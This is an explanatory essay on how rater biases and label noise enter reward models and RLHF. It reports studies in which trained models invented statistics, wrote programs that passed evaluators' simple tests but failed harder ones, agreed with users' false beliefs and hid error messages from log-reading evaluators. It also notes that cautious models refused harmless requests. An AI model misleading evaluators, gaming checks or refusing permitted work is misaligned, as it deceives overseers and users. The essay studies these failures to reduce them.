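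So an answer can benefit from sounding confident without saying that it is. In another part of the project, people saw only the opening words of an AI's reply to a trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A bare "pH = 1.0" may therefore sound as sure as "I'm 100% certain that the pH is 1.0", without sounding like a sales pitch.

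The effect in the preference data is small. The percentages above imply that a hedged answer won about 47 comparisons in 100. Zhou and colleagues didn't check which answers were correct. If models hedge more when they know less, hedged answers will be worse on average, and raters who rejected them may often have been right. The data are consistent with a bias against hedging, but also with raters simply preferring better answers.

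### Answers that agree with someone's beliefs

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more authoritative and better supported by references. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen, with the others held equal.

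No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreeing with the user's beliefs and biases consistently had one of the largest effects, though sounding authoritative had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, but GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so some of the answers counted as truthful may have been false.

In this dataset, the worker who chose between the answers had also written the question, so agreeing with the user meant agreeing with the rater. To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. One was that a solution with a pH of 7 contains no hydrogen or hydroxide ions. (Water with that pH at room temperature contains both, in equal and very small amounts.) A user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply persuasively agreed, and another explained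 why the user was wrong. Five crowd workers, who were not the user and were not allowed to look anything up, chose the reply they thought was better.

The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Both replies were full, well-written paragraphs, so the workers couldn't just pick the one that showed more effort. But the false replies were unusually good, because the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The result therefore tells us more about what happens after a chatbot has learned to persuade than about how often raters fall for everyday mistakes.

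### The same tendency in reward models

A reward model trained on labels like these could pick up the raters' habits. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found signs of this in 2022 when they tested their reward model, which they called a preference model, on comparisons designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better response 86% of the time, but it made three mistakes with high confidence. In all three, it chose a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading response over one that admitted ignorance.

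In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The response that the test counted as better said it didn't know and suggested Google. The other claimed to have searched Google, named a government website and explained the Electoral College. It also said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. Like answer A, this response was specific and orderly, and a reader would have to know the subject to notice its errors.

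Bai and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers had written the bad election response themselves, whereas the reward model had trained only on AI-written text. The reward model may have failed because the examples were unfamiliar. Three examples are also too few to measure a tendency.

Sharma and colleagues' test was larger. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human preferences, to score replies to the 266 misconceptions. The persuasive false reply beat a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still won 45% of the time. The 95% figure partly reflects how unhelpful a bare correction is. The 45% figure is harder to excuse, because those corrections explained the mistake. In related tests, the same reward model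 selected more truthful answers when the researchers added an opening message in which the user asked for honesty, so it evidently had some ability to tell true from false that its usual scores didn't fully reflect.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. A sensible reward model would rate the confident copy higher when the answer was good and lower when it was bad. The models they tested consistently favoured the confident copy in both cases. When the researchers used two different answers and gave the better one a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

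Wording has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used an open-source reward model to score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. The order was the same in the human data.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated such tests on that model and four newer ones, including the top model on a standard ranking of reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to knowledge and reasoning questions. When the same wrong answer appeared with and without this hedge, all five models favoured the version without it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

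Fein and colleagues also selected questions that each of the five reward models got right on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's suggestion on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the model.

The results for length were different. The oldest of the five models scored wordy answers higher, as expected, but several newer ones scored them lower, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Such a reward model might mark down answer A for the wrong reason, its length, and would be just as likely to mark down an answer from a chemist who showed every step.

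These tests show that reward models have this tendency, but they don't show that human raters are its only source. Developers also train reward models on labels from AI systems, and the language models that reward models are built on may already associate a direct style with good answers. How much harm a consistent bias like this does, compared with random mistakes, depends on how the reward model learns from labels.

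### Why models guess even when the grades are correct

Better raters would not remove every reward for false confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring can reward guessing even when every answer is marked correctly. Many tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of success.

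Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with invented facts. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to keep models that guess. This is an argument about which answers the grading rewards, not a measurement of how much of any chatbot's overconfidence comes from it.

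This problem and the raters' one both favour confident answers, but they affect the acid answers differently. A grader who knows the chemistry gives B one point despite its cautious wording, and gives zero to both A and a third answer, "I don't know how to work this out". With a rater who knows no chemistry, B can lose to A. Hiring chemists as raters would help B but would not by itself reward a model for admitting ignorance.

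The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the scoring. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident, and would deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats "I don't know" when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with 80% confidence would lose one point on average by answering. Some school exams have long used this kind of scoring, and the double-or-nothing scheme for raters also uses a confidence threshold.

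### When a definite answer is better

If a chatbot can reliably answer a question about pH, "I'm not sure, but it may be around 2.9" is a worse reply than "about 2.9", because the user has to check an answer that was already right. A rater who marks down the hedge is doing the job properly. Telling the user to try Google is also a poor reply to the election question, because how presidents are elected is common knowledge and the system could have explained it.

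Making a model cautious can also make it less useful. When Hosking and colleagues instructed their models to be cautious, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the refused requests included harmless ones for news summaries and household tips. Kalai and colleagues want models to express more doubt, but they accept that doing so can become silly, as when a chatbot says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

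Zhou and colleagues used a game to measure how misplaced confidence and hedging affect people's decisions. Participants saw questions about obscure capital cities along with answers from an AI agent called Marvin, half of which were wrong. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored zero. When all the correct answers were worded confidently and all the wrong ones were hedged, people made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, five correct answers early in the game were hedged, and people's accuracy fell to 66% over the affected rounds. In a third, five wrong answers were worded confidently, and accuracy fell to 76%.

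Needless hedging therefore did more damage at first. But once Marvin's wording matched his accuracy again, people who had seen the needless hedges recovered to 98%, while those who had seen false confidence reached only 86%. They had apparently learned to distrust what he said, and some began to rely on answers he had hedged. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because each version had only 25 people and the questions were trivia. The scoring also treated a missed correct answer as only a lost opportunity. That's fair for trivia, but someone who trusts a wrong dose of a heart drug loses much more than someone who looks up a right one.

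### What a good label would reward

Raters shouldn't reward doubt for its own sake, then, any more than confidence. A good label would reward confidence that matches the chance of being right, which researchers call calibration. Fein and colleagues set out the order in which a reward model should rank answers. For the acid question it would be:

1. "The pH is about 2.9."
2. "I'm not sure, but I think the pH is about 2.9."
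3. "I'm not sure, but I think the pH is 1.0."
4. "The pH is 1.0."

This order could teach a model when to hedge. Suppose the four replies earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right earns an average of 3*p* points if it answers directly and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it hedges. The direct answer is better only when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, so the model should sound sure only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

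A 50% chance of being right is a low threshold for giving a confident answer about a drug dose. If a confident wrong answer scored −8 instead of 0, a confident answer would earn 3p − 8(1 − p) on average, and the threshold would rise to 90%. A company could set it lower for film trivia and higher for medicine. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that how much doubt a model should express depends on what people use it for.

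But raters can't apply this order unless they know the pH. A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct don't know which way to adjust its score. A single comparison also can't show whether a model is calibrated. Answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong three times in ten, and only a large set of questions with known answers can show whether they are.

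Leng and colleagues tried to correct reward models without such answers. They took existing preference data, attached high and low confidence scores to each answer, and trained the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.4 percentage points smaller for a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model than for one trained without the correction. The chatbot trained with the correction also solved slightly more of the problems.

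This method needs few resources and seems to work when the chosen answer is usually the better one, and the researchers had kept only pairs with a large difference in quality. But it treats the chosen answer as correct. If raters had chosen answer A, the method would train the reward model to favour high confidence in a pH of 1.0.

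## How ratings become a reward model, and what wrong ratings do to it

Each row of a reward model's training data holds a prompt, the answer a rater chose and the answer they passed over. A vote for A or B on the acid question fits this format. The company has to decide what to do with responses that don't fit, such as a skip, a tie or a note reading "I don't know any chemistry".

### Skips, ties and notes

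When a rater skips a comparison, it normally adds no row to the dataset, so hard subjects end up with fewer labels. Suppose a company sends out 10,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 are about chemistry. If raters skip 80% of the chemistry and 5% of everything else, the company keeps 200 chemistry rows out of 8,750, and chemistry's share falls from 10% to about 2%. Those 200 will probably be the easier questions. Users still ask about chemistry just as often, so the reward model has to score those answers using what it learned from topics like cover letters and holiday plans, where a fluent, detailed answer is often the better one.

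The company can drop a tie or record it as half a win for each answer. Recording half a win trains the reward model to score the two answers equally, which makes sense for two equally friendly greetings. On the acid question, it would train the model to score a pH of 1.0 as highly as 2.9. That is better than a vote for A but worse than dropping the tie. A form with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would let the company treat the two cases differently.

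In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people how confident they were that a model's answer was correct, in steps of 25%. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" was recorded as disapproval. For judging a program, people earned $9 if fully confident and right, $4 if 75% confident and right, $2 for "unsure", $2 if 75% confident and wrong, and $1 if fully confident and wrong. Someone with no idea whether the program was correct would average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as real probabilities.

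The standard training formula has no place for notes about missing knowledge, so they change nothing unless somebody builds a step that uses them.

Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it sounds, because people can evidently write a sensible reason for a choice they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses. For four of each person's 20 pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked why. In 91% of these cases, they didn't object. One person had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to Venus, then saw the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information". The swaps may have been easier to miss because these people had no stake in the texts and didn't see the two responses together when asked for their reasons.

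### Weighting raters by skill

When several people judge the same question, a company can do better than a majority vote. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each judge is when nobody knows the correct answers. The method starts from something like a majority vote and measures how often each judge agrees with it. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the judges who agreed more, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

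The weights come from the odds. A rater who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to pick the correct answer as the wrong one, so their vote for B multiplies the odds in B's favour by 9. A vote from a rater who is right 55% of the time multiplies them by only 1.22. If the raters make their mistakes independently, these factors multiply, which means that their logarithms add:

ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20

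ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

About eleven of the weaker raters would therefore have to vote for A to cancel one vote for B from the better rater.

The method goes wrong when raters share a mistake. In the hypothetical group of 100, all 20 chemists choose B but 56 of the others choose A, so the first round takes A as correct and counts every chemist as wrong. If every question in a batch went this way, the chemists' estimated accuracy would be zero and their weight would be negative, so a chemist's vote for B would count as evidence for A. In a batch that mixed chemistry questions with cover letters, the chemists would agree with everyone else about the letters and look like ordinary raters. Gold questions in chemistry would prevent this if the company estimated each rater's skill separately for each subject.

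The method also needs several people to judge the same questions, because agreement can't be measured from a single label. Wu points out that the usual training process assumes one label per pair is enough.

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to simple automatic rules that could vote or abstain. On Anthropic's preference data, a rule that favoured the longer answer voted on 89% of pairs and matched the human choice 52% of the time. A rule against offensive words voted on only 1% of pairs but matched the human choice in 60% of those. By the formula above, the second rule should get about four times the weight of the first where it votes, and none where it abstains. A rater who declines most chemistry questions and judges a few of them well could sensibly be treated the same way. But the rules were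 scored by their agreement with the original raters, so a rule that captured a bias those raters shared would also look accurate.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call the scores of the two answers *a* and *b*, and the gap between them *g* = *b* − *a*. The formula gives the probability that a rater chooses B:

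P = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%.

To learn the scores, the reward model minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted each label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give the standard one, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice:

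loss = −ln(P of the chosen answer)

If the reward model already favours B by 2.20, it gives B a 0.9 probability of being chosen. The loss is −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11 for a vote for B and −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30 for a vote for A. Each vote also shifts the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer, so a vote for B raises it by 0.1 units and a vote for A lowers it by 0.9. This helps the model correct mistakes quickly, but it also means one wrong vote for A can undo the effect of nine right votes for B.

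The gap stops moving when the pushes balance. If a share *p* of raters choose B, that happens when

p × (1 − P) = (1 − p) × P

which simplifies to P = p. The learned gap is then ln(p/(1 − p)), the same log-odds that Dawid and Skene's method uses to weight raters. With plenty of labels and a flexible enough model, the scores therefore reproduce the vote, whatever the reasons behind it.

### Random and directional errors

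Suppose that 90% of well-informed raters would choose B, but 30% of labels get flipped by chance. B then wins whenever a vote for B survives or a vote for A flips:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The learned gap falls from 2.20 to ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. The reward model still scores B above A, but with much less confidence. Random flips would have to affect more than half the labels to reverse the order.

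Directional errors can reverse it much sooner. Suppose that 30% of raters can judge the acid question and are right 95% of the time, while the other 70% pick the confident wrong answer three times in four. B's share of the vote is then

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.46

The gap is now about −0.16, so the reward model scores A above B. Extra raters make this worse. In a majority of three, B wins with probability

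3 × 0.46² × 0.54 + 0.46³ ≈ 0.44

With 101 raters it would win only about one time in five.

A real reward model learns which features preferred answers tend to have, rather than a separate score gap for each question, and applies what it learned to questions no rater has seen. Random rating mistakes don't favour any one feature, so they largely cancel out over thousands of questions. But if raters lean towards confident answers when they can't check them, as experiments on tone suggest, each resulting mistake teaches the model to score confident answers higher.

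### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Most studies of wrong labels test only random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of randomly picked pairs, a protocol it calls standard. It treats the original labels as clean, although real raters produced them.

Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on other labelled pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would detect. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% swapped for a small model and at 33% for a larger one. The small model's result is close to what the formula predicts, since swapping 16% of labels would reduce a gap of 2.20 to about 1.2. The larger model's gap shrank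 less than the formula predicts.

This helps explain why a company might not notice bad labels. Accuracy measures only whether the chosen answer scored higher, so it can look good even as the scores become weaker. Wu also found that the correlation between length and score rose as labels got worse, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random mistakes can therefore make a reward model depend more on superficial features, even if the mistakes don't favour any of those features.

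The effect of mistakes also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, most of the signal remained, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Real mistakes are probably more like the second case, because people make the most mistakes on close calls. But the acid question shows that a pair can be a close call for a rater and clear to a chemist, and Wu's gaps don't measure how hard a pair is for either of them.

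To see how this affects a chatbot's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the response each reward model scored highest. When half the training labels had been swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones. Yet the scores that reward model gave them kept rising as there were more responses to choose from, so anyone watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Wu judged the responses using a reward model trained on the original labels, so the results measure how far the selections departed from the original raters' preferences, which may themselves be wrong.

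Percentages from different studies aren't always comparable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark with the original labels and 0.757 when half of them were arbitrary. An arbitrary choice between two answers is right half the time by luck, so making half the labels arbitrary is closer to swapping a quarter of them. This helps explain why the drop looks far milder than Wu's result at 50%.

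Wrong labels harm even training that uses checkable answers instead of a reward model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose, and that no share was harmless. Models trained on wrong keys also wrote shorter reasoning on a hard mathematics competition, down from 1,343 to 932 tokens (words or pieces of words) when every key was wrong.

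### How many labels are wrong in practice

Estimates of label noise in Anthropic's public dataset are high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39%. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the data and found that, on average, the models scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of pairs. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers only about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants matched the existing labels 56% of the time.

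None of these figures measures how often raters choose the wrong answer to technical questions like the acid one. Most of the dataset is general conversation, where two sensible people can prefer different replies, and a method that looks for noise will count some of that disagreement as error. The figures also average over all subjects. *Optimal Transport* argues that noise concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, which would make the rate for technical questions higher than the average, but nobody has published that rate.

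The clearest real case of human labels being wrong more often than right comes from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices between recordings of simulated pen-handling tasks with the formula that defines success in the simulation. The choices contradicted the formula 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. People may have valued something the formula left out, such as smooth movement, but by the formula's standard, reversing every label would have improved the data.

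### Training methods that tolerate errors

If errors are random and a company knows their rate *e*, it can undo them with simple arithmetic:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an observed share of 0.66 and a flip rate of 30%, the correction gives 0.36/0.4 = 0.9, the original preference. In the directional case, where B got 46% of the vote, the same correction lowers B's share to 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. This makes the reward model favour A more strongly, because the correction assumes that the majority is right despite the noise.

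Wang and colleagues tried to find individual wrong labels. They used the average gap across their ten reward models to measure how far to trust each label, then grouped the pairs by that average and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing, and the remaining pairs were useful for training. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made those pairs helpful for training too.

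GPT-4's judgments supported this sorting. Its choices matched the original labels for 96% of the 500 most trusted pairs in a test set, 54% of pairs with gaps near zero and 16% of the 500 least trusted pairs. According to a later version of GPT-4, chatbots trained with the repaired labels gave clearly better replies to harmful requests but improved less on ordinary requests for help, which include technical questions.

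Their other main repair, label smoothing, is milder. It treats each label as, say, 90% certain instead of 100%, so the loss is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by 2.20, and training doesn't push them further apart. This limits the damage from any one wrong label but also weakens correct labels, including a chemist's.

Flipping can fail because all ten reward models learned from the same raters. If most labels on questions like the acid one favour the confident wrong answer, A, and a chemist's vote for B is the exception, all ten models may score A higher. The method would then flip the chemist's correct label. Throwing out suspicious pairs has the same weakness. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that a chatbot did better when its reward model had trained only on "robust" pairs rather than the full dataset. That is good evidence that some pairs do more harm than good for general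 conversation, but on a technical subject, the rare correct label might be the one that looks least robust.

*CleanRM* (2026) makes the more suitable assumption that the chance of a wrong label differs from pair to pair, and uses a few clean labels to guide training on many noisy ones. This could suit a company that can afford to have a chemist label a few hundred questions but not a hundred thousand. Like gold questions, the clean labels would have to cover chemistry.

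Better algorithms have so far been a poor substitute for better labels on checkable questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive* tested improved training methods with half the answer keys wrong. None of them gained more than 2% on every benchmark at once, and all fell 3.1% to 7.3% short of ordinary training on clean data.

### How training turns a small bias into a habit

A reward gap of −0.16 looks harmless, since it reflects a vote of only 54 to 46 for the wrong answer. But a chatbot trained to get high scores doesn't copy the vote. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual aim of training, which is to raise the score while staying close to the original chatbot. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

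old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose the chatbot originally writes answers like A 30% of the time and answers like B 70% of the time, so the odds of A are 3 to 7. Training multiplies those odds by e^(0.16β). With β = 10, the factor is about 5, and the chatbot now writes A 68% of the time. With β = 20, it writes A 91% of the time. Under the random errors described earlier, B's reward is higher by 0.66, and with β = 10 the chatbot would write A less than once in a thousand answers. The two kinds of error therefore lead to opposite results, even though the directional case differs from an even split by only four votes in a hundred.

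A company can also use a reward model without changing the chatbot, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. The size of the gap in scores then doesn't matter. If A always scores slightly higher than B, the user sees A whenever it is among the generated answers, which happens 76% of the time with four answers and 99.7% with sixteen.

Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour goes with high enough scores among the answers the chatbot already gives. If a chatbot understands weak acids and almost never writes A, training has very little to amplify, so the danger is greatest on questions the chatbot gets right only some of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, as training goes on, the chatbot may also write answers unlike any that raters compared. The reward model's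 scores are less trustworthy for those answers.

Their analysis concerns agreement with users' false beliefs, and it identifies which votes matter most. Under weak training pressure, the direction depends on the average *log-odds* of the vote across pairs, and this can differ from the majority. Suppose that raters favour the agreeable wrong answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correct answer 99% of the time in the tenth. The wrong answers get 54% of all votes. But the average log-odds in their favour are

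0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

so the reward model ends up favouring correct answers. A few comparisons that raters can judge decisively may thus outweigh many in which they lean slightly the wrong way. This assumes that the reward model can carry the lesson from one pair to the others.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several ordinary answers, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. The instructed replies may differ from what a chatbot would write unprompted.

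Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022, because a rater who holds the misconception in the question will favour answers that agree with it. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score when a reply agrees with a false belief, but applying the penalty requires knowing that the belief is false.

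### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model better at convincing people without making it more correct. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a hard puzzle, and a set of tests showed whether the program worked.

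The researchers trained the story model twice, once using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once using a reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in its set. This reward matched human verdicts nearly as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

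The evaluators were better qualified than many raters. For the stories, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs, they recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task. The answers came from the models before and after training, and the evaluators didn't know which version had written each one.

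| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Share of evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

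Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The researchers calculated the last column only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Carelessness doesn't explain this, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The model had learned to write tangled programs, with fewer separate functions, that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. On the stories, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, though the model had made up the statistics.

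The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much to read in three minutes. Like the rater with the acid question, the evaluators had the answer available but couldn't get to it in time. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled evaluators much less often.

### The dispute over the experiment

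Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found serious problems. The story model usually couldn't have known the correct answer, because the code cut each story to under 500 tokens. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, never the story, so both kinds of model had little to rely on except how persuasive the argument sounded.

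The critics then retrained the model that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original's had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story evidently accounted for most of the improvement. In their rerun of the original setup, training had raised the reward while lowering accuracy. This didn't happen with the newer model, even with the shortened story, so that part of the result seems to depend on details such as which language model the researchers used.

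The critique is also limited, because the critics reran one of the three cases and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong it is in ordinary practice. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack time to check long documents. The critics object that Wen and colleagues never mention this in their paper.

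The original experiment is weak evidence about companies that give their models full documents. It's better evidence about cases where the reward model can't check the answer and the chatbot lacks the information to produce it, which is close to what happens when non-chemists label hard chemistry questions. The corrected version offers some hope that being right becomes the easiest way to earn a high score once both models have the information they need.

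A separate paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports the general concern. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased the model's use of empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Evaluators who see only part of what matters

A theory by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explains when to expect such results. They assume an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest and chooses whatever seems best given that belief. Ordinary RLHF then teaches the AI to maximise how good its behaviour *looks*. For any behaviour,

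apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose answer B is worth 8 points to the user and the rater judges it correctly, while answer A is worth 1 but looks like a 9. Training favours A because the rater overestimates it by eight points. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The term describes the effect on the rater's beliefs, whether or not the AI intends it.

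Suppose the rater distrusts short answers and rates B a 4. If the chatbot pads B with three pages of working, the user has to search for the number, so the answer is worth only 6, but the rater recognises its value and rates it a 6. Training therefore favours the padded version. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the AI gives up real value to avoid an underestimate.

They proved that at least one of the two must occur whenever ordinary RLHF settles on an inferior behaviour and ranks it above the truly best one. This follows from the equation, because a behaviour with a lower true value can have a higher apparent value only if its overestimate is larger or its underestimate is smaller than the best behaviour's. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. It also covers direct preference optimisation,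 so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated tasks in which an AI installs software and an evaluator reads the log. If the evaluator was too trusting of a log with no errors in it, the AI learned to hide error messages. If the evaluator was too suspicious of a silent log, the AI filled it with unwanted detail. The AI switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the mathematics predicted. The evaluators were artificial, and the tests don't show how often real chatbots behave this way. Lang and colleagues cite Wen's experiment as evidence from real models, but that support is now weaker.

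The theory mainly concerns evaluators who can't see something, such as a hidden error message, whereas the rater with the acid question can read every word of both answers. But Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who doesn't fully *understand* the situation may also miss a lie, and the equation applies equally well to that case. The theory also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed during training, which is more doubtful. Raters who keep seeing chatbots bluff about chemistry might become more suspicious, and a perfectly rational evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaved would not be fooled on average.

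A company that knew what its evaluators believed could account for those beliefs when learning from their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The AI found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices could not show which was better. Likewise, if a rater would react identically to a sound derivation and a flawed one, no number of labels from that rater could distinguish them, even if the company knew exactly how the rater made each choice.

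## How gaps in knowledge enter written training answers

Raters also write and correct answers for a model to imitate. If a rater who knows no chemistry writes answer A as the ideal reply to the acid question, fine-tuning trains the model to give that reply, without using a reward model or comparing the reply with a better one.

### Why a wrong answer differs from a wrong vote

A model imitates an answer one word at a time. At each point it gives every possible next word a probability, and training tries to reduce the loss

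loss = −(sum of ln P over the words the rater wrote)

Each training step raises the score of the word the rater wrote in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that word, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its own probability. Suppose that after "the pH is", the model would continue with "2.9" 80% of the time and "1.0" 5% of the time. If the rater wrote "1.0", training raises the score of "1.0" by 0.95 units and lowers that of "2.9" by 0.80. If the rater had written "2.9", its score would have risen by only 0.20.

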